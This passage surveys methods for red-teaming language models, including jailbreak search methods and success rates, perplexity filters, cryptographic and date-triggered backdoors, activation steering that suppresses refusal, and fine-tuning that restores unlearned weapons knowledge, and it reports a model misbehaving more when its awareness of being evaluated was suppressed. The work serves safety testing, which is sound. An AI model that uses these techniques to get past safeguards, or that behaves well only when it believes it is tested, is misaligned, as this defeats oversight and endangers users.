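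The main experiments used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and two collections of harmful requests, SorryBench and ORBench. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of five neuron-based measures by 22% on SorryBench and 43% on ORBench, but raised the RACC average by only 1% and 3%. Drawing 100 test prompts from ten categories of harm instead of two raised RACC by 52% and the neuron-based average by 1%.

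This can help a tester choose prompts. In one experiment, half of the available prompts were either harmless or rewordings of others. The researchers ranked batches by how much coverage they added and took the top half. On SorryBench, 70% of the prompts chosen with RACC were useful. With the neuron-based measures, only 25% were useful, which is worse than the 50% or so expected from choosing at random.

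The evidence that RACC favours dangerous prompts is weaker. On average, successful jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) added more coverage than the same number of other harmful prompts, 8% against 6% on SorryBench and 18% against 11% on ORBench. But the two were equal on SorryBench for one model, Vicuna. When Wei and colleagues tried other settings on Vicuna, the jailbreaks mostly added less, although the researchers describe the results as showing the opposite. One of the prompts that added most to the count of pairs was a question about how to protect user data from hackers, which few people would call an attack. It activated 24 directions at once, which makes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs.

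RACC also depends on which harms the first 100 prompts contain. When the test prompts came from entirely different categories, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. A tester trying to maximise the score would therefore tend to neglect harms missing from the original list, the same gap that Gaikwad describes in threat models. The method also requires access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through its developer's interface. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

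### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Some studies suggest that tests with higher coverage expose more errors. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that tests covering more of a network's critical pathways, the chains of neurons that contribute most to its decisions, failed more often. *NPC* (2022), which measures coverage along similar paths, found that coverage mostly rose as the researchers added inputs that the network got wrong.

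The second result shows that inputs already known to cause errors tend to raise coverage. It does not follow that inputs which raise coverage tend to cause errors, which is what a tester needs to know. Random noise also raises coverage. The size of the test set can also mislead, because adding tests can never lower coverage or the number of failures found. The two will rise together as the set grows, even if coverage is useless for choosing tests.

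Studies that looked for a more direct link have mostly been discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and rarely found a significant correlation. According to Guo and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2019 that high-coverage tests succeeded mainly because the generators made them adversarially. On natural images, neuron-based coverage had no significant correlation with errors. Yan and colleagues later compared test sets of equal size and found that surprise coverage, which measures how far a network's activity departs from its activity on the training data, rose with the share of adversarial images, while the neuron-based measures did not.

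The case for coverage as a guide to diversity is better. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of different classes in a test set, especially when there were few classes. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found that generators guided by coverage were less effective than gradient-based ones, which use a network's gradients to push an input towards an error. But retraining a network on the gradient-based tests did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided tests had revealed, so a tester who used only gradient-based tests would have missed some failures.

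Coverage does not measure safety. A direction or neuron counts as covered once a single prompt activates it, even if the model refused that prompt and would comply with the next one that activates it. The shop could reasonably use coverage to discover that 900 of its 1,000 test emails are the same refund demand in different words, and replace most of them. It would still have to count how many of the new emails produced an undeserved refund.

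## Adversarial search and the inputs it misses

Adversarial search favors tests that bring the system closer to failure, unlike a coverage measure, which rewards difference from earlier tests even if the system handles the new test perfectly. Adversarial search can therefore find failures that tests chosen at random or only for variety would miss, but only among the inputs the tester allows it to try.

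### The parts of a search

An adversarial search has five parts. For the shop's email agent, they might be as follows:

| Part | Example for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent issues a refund that the customer is not owed |
| Allowed inputs | Emails of up to 2,000 words from a customer with one past order |
| Scoring rule | 0 for a refusal, 1 for a promise to look into it, 2 for a partial refund, 3 for a full refund |
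| Search procedure | Keep the ten highest-scoring emails, rewrite them and try again |
| Query budget | 5,000 emails |

The task is then to find, within the query budget, the allowed input x that maximises S(x, M(x)), where M(x) is the system's response and S is the score. Partial credit matters because, if the rule scored only full refunds, a nearly successful email would score the same as a hopeless one, and the search would be little better than guessing until its first success.

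A search that only maximises the score may return a hundred rewordings of one trick. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore look for a whole set of prompts. They maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ Vⱼ(pᵢ, M(pᵢ))

where Vⱼ scores prompt pᵢ and its response for threat category j, and wⱼ is the weight of that category. The set has a maximum size, a minimum diversity and a minimum share of categories in which at least one prompt must succeed. A hundred rewordings would fail the diversity requirement.

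The tester also has to decide how to divide the queries among risk categories. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one model writes the tests and another judges the target's responses. To choose the next category, the system draws a random number for each category from a distribution with an average of (failures + 1) / (tests + 2), and picks the category with the highest draw. Suppose the email agent has failed three of ten fraud tests and none of ten privacy tests, and nobody has tested its handling of attachments. The averages are 33% for fraud, 8% for privacy and 50% for attachments, so attachments will probably come next. As a category accumulates tests, its draws vary less, and the search settles on the categories where the target fails most often.

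The search found failures at a higher rate than replaying fixed prompts did, for every target that had a baseline. Part of the difference comes from the design, because a search that keeps returning to weak spots will record more failures than one that moves on. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not show how often failures occur in deployment. They also found that the kinds of failures varied with the models that wrote and judged the tests. A search that maximises a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's, so somebody has to read the transcripts.

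### People, language models and gradients

Human experts can notice harms that nobody listed in advance, which is Gaikwad's main reason for keeping them. But people are slow and expensive, and they rarely try inputs that look like nonsense. They also bring their own assumptions. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets and concluded that practitioners' ideas about risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

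Language models can write thousands of readable prompts in the time a person takes to write a few. In experiments by Wei, Chen and colleagues, an automated search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The program's advantage would probably be larger if the comparison were per dollar. But the researchers fixed the six threat categories beforehand, so the count does not measure the ability to identify new ones.

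Model-written prompts tend to repeat whatever worked before. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model, the investigator, to write prompts that make a target model produce a given response. They first ran ordinary prompts through the target and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. They then rewarded it for prompts that made the desired response more likely. Some versions learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text. When the researchers penalised prompts like those from earlier rounds, the investigator found other strategies, such as opening with a summary that leads naturally to the text. On part of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the method succeeded every time against Llama 3.1 8B and 98% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B.

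Gradient-based search changes the prompt's tokens directly, using the model's weights to estimate which replacements would make a forbidden response more likely. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. A related method, random search, changes tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't need the weights if the attacker can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible responses. Both methods usually produce a string that no person would write.

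### How the allowed set gives a success its meaning

If a rule checks only whether a sentence appears in the output, asking the model to repeat that sentence counts as a success. This reveals little about the model, because the person asking already had the sentence. Similarly, a search that can edit the email agent's developer message can succeed by adding an instruction to refund everyone, but this doesn't show that any customer could do the same. If the search can write only customer emails, a success reveals a flaw that a thief could use.

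Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set out the allowed inputs explicitly. Their attacker sends one message and cannot remove the system message or write the start of the model's reply. The message must also resemble real text, which they measure by perplexity. Their version looks at pairs of neighbouring tokens:

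perplexity = (1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … )^(1/n)

Here P(w₂ | w₁) is how often token w₂ follows token w₁ in a collection of a trillion tokens of text, and n is the number of pairs. If every token had a one-in-50 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers set a perplexity limit that 99.9% of ordinary text stays within.

This limit stopped almost all the strings from the original gradient and random searches. But when the researchers changed the searches to consider only strings within the limit, most of the successes came back. The averages for ten open-weight models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, were:

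| Search | Success with no limit | Success within the limit, after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Random token changes (PRS) | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-based (GCG) | 28% | 24% |
| Prompts rewritten by a language model (PAIR) | 13% | 13% |

A developer who tested the filter only on old attack strings would have concluded that it nearly solved the problem. The limit is also weaker than it sounds, because it checks only whether neighbouring tokens go together, so a string can pass without making sense as a whole.

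Unreadable strings can be meaningful to a model. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, found that they could replace many ordinary prompts with unintelligible ones that produce similar behaviour. A string that looks like noise may therefore expose the same weakness as a sentence a customer could write, so a developer should not dismiss the failure just because the string is unreadable.

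### Making attacks resemble real prompts

Instead of a fixed limit, the tester can make realism part of the score. Li and colleagues add a term that rewards varied prompts and another that penalises prompts the target model finds improbable. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, compare the prompts with those of real users. They trained GPT-2 on user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and used it to calculate what they call fidelity:

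fidelity = average over harm categories of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of generated prompts)

A score of 1 means the generated prompts are as predictable as real ones, and a score of 0.5 means their perplexity is about twice as high.

The attacks target 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime and defamation, instead of a fixed list of requests. A language model writes thousands of prompts from a description of each category. The researchers send each prompt to the target model five times and count it as a success only if a judge model finds all five responses unsafe. They then train the attacking model on its successes. If they want more realistic prompts, they also train it on pairs in which one successful prompt is more like real user text than the other.

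The results against Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Attacking model | Success rate | Categories with over 10% success | Distinct topics per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.1% | 9 of 14 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 13 of 14 | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 50.9% | 12 of 14 | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for success, diversity and fidelity | 48.4% | 12 of 14 | 321 | 0.506 |

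Training for success alone made the prompts less realistic. Training for fidelity as well raised the score from 0.433 to 0.553 and lowered the success rate by only about five percentage points. This is encouraging for testers who want realistic attacks but less so for the developer, because it means that many of the model's failures do not depend on strange wording.

Fidelity measures a message's wording, however, and is a poor guide to how often anyone sends a message like it. A request for help with a murder can be as fluent as a request for a recipe. Predictable text scores well even if it is repetitive, which may be why the number of topics fell slightly when the researchers trained for fidelity. ShareGPT's users are also not the shop's customers, and the researchers calculated fidelity only for English prompts.

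The same work shows how much a headline success rate depends on the budget. On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded on 99.5% of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 96.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. But for each request the attacker could try 30 prompts, and one success was enough. If every prompt had only a 10% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be

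1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A model that refused nine prompts out of ten would then appear almost defenceless. That conclusion is right for an attacker who can send 30 emails, but it is badly misleading as an estimate of how likely a typical hostile email is to succeed.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Wang and colleagues point out that a tester who tries one successful jailbreak and stops will report a 100% failure rate. If the same tester also tries 99 that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, although the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

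### Looking for failures in ordinary conversations

Some failures occur without an attacker. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for kinds of question instead of individual prompts. One model proposes a category, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, and another writes realistic questions that fit it. A category's score is the average severity of the target model's violations across those questions. A filter lowers the score of questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

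Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist. One model suggested sexist course names when asked for funny ones for a women's graduation party. Questions about the future of technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list, a combination few people would think of testing. With the same number of queries, both search methods found categories of inputs that produced worse responses than those found by random sampling.

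A category is better evidence of a practical problem than a single string, because a new question of the same kind will probably cause the same failure. But the search ranks categories by how badly the model behaves within them, not by how often users ask such questions, so the worst category could still be very rare.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has studied behaviour that is rare even in response to questions that can trigger it. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that profiles research organisations, Transluce trained agents to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviours in open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The models sometimes encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

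The search is difficult because it lacks feedback. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in a million responses, an agent that samples 100 responses will almost always see none, so it cannot tell that this prompt is better than one that never produces the behaviour. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, Schwettmann explains that the lab uses a second model to propose responses and calculates the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often a prompt produces the behaviour.

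Such a limit comes from adding up the probabilities of specific responses. Suppose the second model writes three different responses that encourage self-harm, and the target would produce the first with a probability of two in ten million and the others with a probability of one in ten million each. The target's total chance of encouraging self-harm must then be at least four in ten million, because these responses are among the ways it can happen. A slightly better prompt raises that figure slightly, so the agent can learn from the increase long before it sees the behaviour in a normal sample.

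The bound applies to the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt shows the behaviour. It does not cover the chance that anyone sends the prompt, and Schwettmann says the lab's search methods do not estimate how likely the situations are in the real world. How often harm occurs depends on both probabilities. If one message in 100,000 describes the situation and one answer in 1,000 is then harmful, the harm occurs once in 100 million messages. At ChatGPT's 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 25 times a day.

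*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) combines the search with an explicit distribution of prompts to estimate how often severe responses occur under that distribution. It reaches rare events in stages. If one prompt in ten passes a first level of severity and one in ten of those passes a second, the chance of passing both is one in 100. The estimates agreed closely with ordinary random sampling wherever the researchers ran both, but the researchers have not validated the method for much rarer events. The estimates apply to the shop's customers only if the chosen distribution resembles the emails they send.

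### The dispute over realistic threat models

Wang and colleagues argue that researchers spend too much effort on attackers who do not exist. Much of the work on chatbots involves searching for a single message that produces forbidden text, but real conversations have many turns, and models trained to resist single messages often remain vulnerable to attacks over several turns. Studies also tend to give the attacker unlimited queries, but a real attacker who sends thousands of suspicious messages may lose their account, and the developer may fix the weakness in the meantime.

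Wang and colleagues also object to attacks that require the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model for a few steps, which is generally enough to remove its refusals, so they don't need an elaborate string. Wang and colleagues still see a use for these attacks when a developer wants to strengthen a model before offering it through an interface.

Their alternative is to test the whole system, which for the shop would mean the agent together with its refund tool, its email filters and the staff who watch for fraud. A model that is safe alone can become dangerous when it can make payments, and a weak model may do little harm if staff notice the first few bad refunds and block the sender. The testers should also attack the monitoring by trying to get refunds without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing each safeguard separately where possible,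 because a strong safeguard can hide the flaws in a weak one. If the email filter blocks every hostile message in the test, the shop doesn't learn what the agent would do if a filter update later let one through.

The main reply is that automation makes odd inputs reachable. No customer would type a string of unrelated word fragments, but a program can generate one, and anyone can paste it into an email or hide it in white text on a white background. Once one person has run the search, thousands can copy the result. The adapted searches that Boreiko and colleagues ran support this reply, because a filter against unnatural text reduced their success only modestly.

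Query limits also protect less than they appear to. Hu and colleagues did most of their search on small open models and sent GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 only the 30 best prompts for each request. Neither model's developer could have noticed or blocked the thousands of earlier attempts.

The point about retraining applies to people who want harmful text from their own copy of a model, but not to someone trying to defraud the shop. If the shop uses an open-weight model, a thief can search for a working string on a private copy but cannot retrain the shop's copy. The string is the thief's only means of attack, so a search that uses the weights is a realistic test.

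Testers can resolve much of the disagreement by separating what an attacker can deliver from how an attacker writes. A threat model should exclude inputs the attacker cannot deliver, such as a forged developer message, but it should include an email the attacker can send even if no normal person would write it. Style is a sensible guide when testing for accidental failures, because ordinary customers do not send the output of a search program. Wang and colleagues have good reason to ask for more tests with several turns, tools and monitoring, none of which requires testers to ignore strange strings.

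### Triggers that search cannot find

A search can miss a failure because it is too limited or uses a badly chosen set of inputs. Someone who trains a model can also plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that causes a failure no practical search will find, even if the input that triggers it is in the allowed set. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by making tiny changes to their applications, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

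Their construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company trains an ordinary classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. It adds a routine that treats some of the small details in each application as a message and a signature.
3. If the signature is not valid, the classifier gives its ordinary answer.
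4. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer that the company wants.

The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without the secret key it would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. If an input had to contain the right 256-bit code, for example, a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts.

Cleverer guessing does not help, because a failed signature check does not show how close the guess was. A fuzzer can find the characters "%PDF" one at a time if the program responds differently to each correct one, but an application with an almost valid signature gets the same answer as one with no signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ. Seeing working backdoored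 applications does not enable the bank to make a new one either.

This guarantee covers a tester who can only query the classifier. Someone who reads its code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from a tester with the full model and its training data, but only for two simple kinds of model: networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs and models that rely on randomly chosen features. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) stresses that these stronger results do not apply to all deep learning models, and proposes constructions for language models and for networks whose workings have been deliberately obscured.

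The proofs show that even extensive adversarial testing can't be guaranteed to expose every deliberate flaw. They don't show that any model in use has such a backdoor, and they cover only backdoors that a trainer plants on purpose. Accidental flaws are unlikely to be as well hidden as a backdoor based on a cryptographic signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues considered defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could ask for proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure and chose the random numbers honestly. Producing this proof takes a lot of work, and it does not help much if the bank also relies on the company to design the procedure. Further training by the bank may leave the backdoor intact. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt the signature, but the bank has to know roughly how large the hidden changes are, and a company that expects the noise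 can make those changes larger.

A trigger can also be a condition that becomes true only after release. Suppose somebody trained the email agent to approve every refund after 1 January 2028. A search that varies only customer emails will never find this trigger, because the date in the system message stays the same. A tester who thinks of this possibility can change the date, but the model might recognise from other clues that the date is false and behave as it does in tests, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

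Other conditions are harder to fake. A trigger might require the solution to an unsolved mathematical problem, which the model could check but the tester could not supply. The input would be possible on the day of the test but reachable only after somebody published the solution.

### What a failed search leaves open

If 5,000 hostile emails produce no undeserved refund, the shop knows only that this procedure found no successful email within the allowed set and budget. A different search might find one. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, gradient-based search succeeded on 10% of requests, while random search succeeded on 97%. A tester who had run only the gradient-based search would have thought the model fairly safe.

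The shop should therefore record all five parts of the search with the result, including what the search could not change. It can also test the search by planting a known weakness in a copy of the agent, such as approving any refund for a customer who mentions a particular supplier. If the search misses this weakness, its failure to find one in the real agent is only weak evidence that none exists. Finding it gives the shop some reason to trust the search on weaknesses that are similarly hard to find, although the chance that a rarer one remains depends on how the search chose its inputs.

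A clean result is more informative about accidental flaws when the searches are more varied and have a larger budget. But a million failed attempts to find a well-made cryptographic backdoor are hardly more informative than one. To guard against such a backdoor, the shop has to rely on what it knows about whoever trained the model and on controls that work whatever the model does, such as requiring staff to approve every refund above £50.

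## Testing and training on inputs and internal states that cannot occur

An adversarial search has to find an input that causes a failure. A tester with access to a model's internals can instead change its internal state directly. This makes failures much easier to produce, but there may be no input that could put the model in the same state. Such a failure might reveal a weakness that a real input, such as an email, will later exploit, or it might only happen when someone alters the model's internals. Developers face a similar question when they train a model to be more robust. Training on conditions that will never occur often takes fewer resources than training on realistic ones, but developers need to know whether it improves the model's behavior in real use.

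### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. It adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's hidden states (activations) while it runs.

To make a steering vector for refusal, a tester runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points roughly from compliance towards refusal. Subtracting it from the activations can make a model answer requests it normally refuses. A tester could make a similar vector for the shop's email agent by comparing deserved refund requests with undeserved ones, and use it to push the agent towards treating every request as deserved.

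Researchers have often taken the success of steering as evidence that safety training is brittle. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) object that ordinary users control only the text. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the same internal state as steering.

### Why no prompt produces a steered state

The argument starts from the fact that prompts are countable, since one could in principle list them all, shortest first. An activation is a list of real numbers, and such lists form a continuum. Prompts can therefore reach only scattered points among the possible activations, like the whole numbers on a line.

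Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved that if training starts from random weights, two different prompts lead to different activations with probability 1. Each reachable activation therefore comes from a single prompt.

Steering moves the activation away from one of these points. It could land on another only if the steering vector exactly equalled the gap between the two. A vector chosen at random has no chance of doing so, but testers compute steering vectors from the model's own activations, which makes a coincidence harder to rule out. Mishra and colleagues therefore take any two prompts, s and s′, and define

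d(θ) = ‖a(s′) − ã(s)‖²

Here θ denotes the model's weights, a(s′) is the ordinary activation for s′, and ã(s) is the steered activation for s. The value of d is zero only if the two activations match.

If the model's building blocks are smooth enough, d is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or has zero probability of being zero at random weights. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing, for every pair of prompts, a set of weights for which d is above zero. Each pair therefore has zero probability of matching, and because the pairs are countable, the probability that any of them match is also zero. This remains true after a finite number of training steps.

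A tester could still build a vector to make one token's activation match one from another prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations almost surely stop matching at the next token.

Like many network verifiers, the proof does not account for rounding. Suppose a model's activations each consist of 2,000 numbers stored in 16 bits. There are then 2^32,000, or about 10^9,633, possible activations but 10^10,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation. This does not imply that any prompt shares an activation with a steered model, and a prompt that imitated steering would have to match at many tokens. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover rounding, although they found the same pattern in a model whose weights they had rounded to four bits.

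### Looking for the missing prompts

The researchers also searched for matching prompts on three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with at most about a billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an evil persona, with ten prompts for each.

Their first method, SipIt, works backwards from activations to a prompt. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the given activation, keeps that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations on all three models, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced the ordinary answer.

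SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, the researchers put up to 64 examples in front of a harmful request, each showing a similar request and a compliant answer. On the Llama model, the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Automated prompt optimisation did not find a prompt that matched the steered activations either. These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the claim that no match exists depends on the proof.

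### The same behaviour by another route

An undeserved refund matters to the shop whichever internal state leads to it, and an email might cause one through a quite different state. Mishra and colleagues write in a diagram caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but their theorem is about activations and does not rule out a real prompt producing the same behaviour.

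Their own experiments show the difference. With 32 or 64 examples in the prompt, the Llama model often stopped refusing harmful requests, even though its activations were further from the steered ones than before. The researchers also made models begin their replies with the word "Here", which tends to lead into compliance. They tried this on 572 harmful requests and compared it with steering:

| Model | Complied with no attack | Complied when the reply began with "Here" | Complied when steered |
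|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The researchers looked for set phrases to decide whether a model had refused, so a useless answer without such a phrase could count as compliance. The percentages are probably too high, but the differences are large. In the first three rows, steering revealed a weakness that a simpler attack could also exploit. In the last row, the model completely resisted the simpler attack but failed under steering. A tester who saw only the steering results could not have told these cases apart.

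The "Here" attack may itself be unreachable, because a customer who can only send email does not control the start of the model's reply.

Mishra and colleagues leave open how closely a prompt can match steered activations, and an approximate match might be enough to reproduce the behaviour. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for 20-token strings that, when added to a prompt, bring the activations as close as possible to steered ones. On Gemma 2 2B, a steering vector for answering in German produced German answers to 90% of 30 English prompts, and the strings did so for 87%. On three other small models, the strings succeeded on 97% to 100% of prompts.

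Akar's target was easier than Mishra and colleagues', because Akar steered only the few formatting tokens between the prompt and the reply. German is also an easy case, since a user can ask for it. For refusal, the strings only partly reproduced the effect, and a close match in activations did not guarantee the behaviour.

Akar also let the search use arbitrary embeddings that correspond to no token. Up to 97% of the prompts then received answers in German. But when Akar replaced each embedding with that of the nearest real token, none of the answers were in German. An impossible input and a possible one can therefore have different effects even when they are close together.

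Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked the converse question of when steering can imitate a prompt. They studied a single attention head, one of the components through which tokens exchange information, and held the rest of the model's state fixed. Under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token has exactly the same effect on the head's output as adding a token to the prompt. If the state of the token receiving the information changes, the error grows at most in proportion to that state's distance from the states where the match is exact.

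Zhu and Zhu do not extend this result to a whole model, which would need a match in every head and layer. The result is compatible with the proof about steered states, because two different states can produce the same output from one head. But it suggests that steering and prompting are more similar than the proof alone might imply.

### The case for testing with internal access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. The worst behaviour found by searching through prompts is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. Some failures are easier to produce by changing the model's activations, which represent concepts more abstractly than text does. For example, an auditor can try the concept "this customer deserves a refund" directly, without guessing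 which words would evoke it.

As with over-approximation in reachability analysis, a model that behaves well in every state of a set containing all the reachable internal states must behave well in the reachable ones. But a tester who perturbs activations only searches that set, rather than covering all of it as a verifier does, and may miss failures. If the tester finds a failure, they still have to determine whether any input could cause the same behaviour.

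Tests that use only prompts have the opposite strengths. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that their results reflect how the system would behave in practice. If an email tricks the agent in such a test, the condition was clearly possible, as long as the test used the same set-up as the shop.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined how well tests with internal access predict failures on new prompts. They used model tampering, which means changing a model's activations or weights to bring out harmful behaviour. They compare this to designing buildings for loads several times greater than expected.

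They took Llama 3 8B and used eight methods to make it unlearn biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Saving the model at several stages gave them 65 versions. They attacked each one with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of tampering, and measured how much knowledge came back on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%. The best versions from three of the methods and the original model scored as follows:

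| Method | Before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering showed that representation rerouting had mostly hidden the knowledge, though a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it had removed nearly all of it. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, was the strongest form of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied attacks that most of the researchers could not see in advance, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those in 60 versions.

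Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, but such an estimate can be too cautious to be useful. Fine-tuning brought most of the unlearned models back close to the original model's score, so it hardly distinguished the models whose knowledge a clever prompt could recover from the rest. Milder tampering, such as small changes to activations or fine-tuning on unrelated text, better indicated which models were more vulnerable to prompts. When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is modest, and all the models came from one 8-billion-parameter original.

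Steering can also remove an artificial feature of a test. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When testers used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated, it misbehaved more often, in 8% of cases with one vector. There may be no prompt that produces that exact state, but the finding is worrying because real users will often interact with a model that doesn't suspect it is being tested. However, the steering may have changed other things besides the suspicion.

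### When tampering becomes reachable

Steering and retraining become reachable when a model's weights are released or stolen, and some developers offer retraining through their interfaces. A person who has the weights can also make the effect of steering permanent by removing the refusal direction from the weights. That copy will then answer ordinary prompts that the original model would refuse.

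*TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tampering attacks and defences for testing models, notes that such techniques are becoming more accessible and that the best open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones. Che and colleagues undid the unlearning with at most 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the test score by more than 25 percentage points. A developer that plans to release weights therefore needs to test for tampering as an ordinary threat. Che and colleagues add that Meta reportedly did not test for it before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

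The shop's customers can only send email, so a failure under tampering is at most a hint about where to look for dangerous emails. A sensible next step would be to search adversarially for emails that cause the same behaviour.

### Training on attacks that could not happen

Researchers took up the second question, whether training on impossible conditions helps in possible ones, before chatbots became widespread. The usual way to harden a model is to generate inputs that fool it, label them with the right answers and train on them. Realistic attacks are slow to generate because the altered program must still run or the altered sentence must still make sense. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) found that realistic examples took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long to generate as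 unrealistic ones. The largest gap was for malware, where a working program took 45 seconds to generate and an altered list of measurements took 0.002 seconds.

They studied classifiers for text, for network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and for Windows malware. The table gives the share of realistic attacks that the classifiers handled correctly:

| Classifier | Without hardening | Hardened with cheap unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
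|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

The easily generated examples gave the botnet detector complete protection against this attack. They helped the text classifiers a little and made almost no difference to the malware detector. Generating four times as many did not improve the results for text or malware.

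Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing how the attacks change an input. A detector sees a program or a stream of traffic as a list of measurements, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. An attack moves the point in some direction and by some distance. Cosine similarity measures whether two attacks move it in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same and 0 meaning unrelated. The researchers measure the distance relative to the nearest genuine example of the class that the attacker wants to imitate:

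aggressiveness = distance moved / distance to the nearest such example

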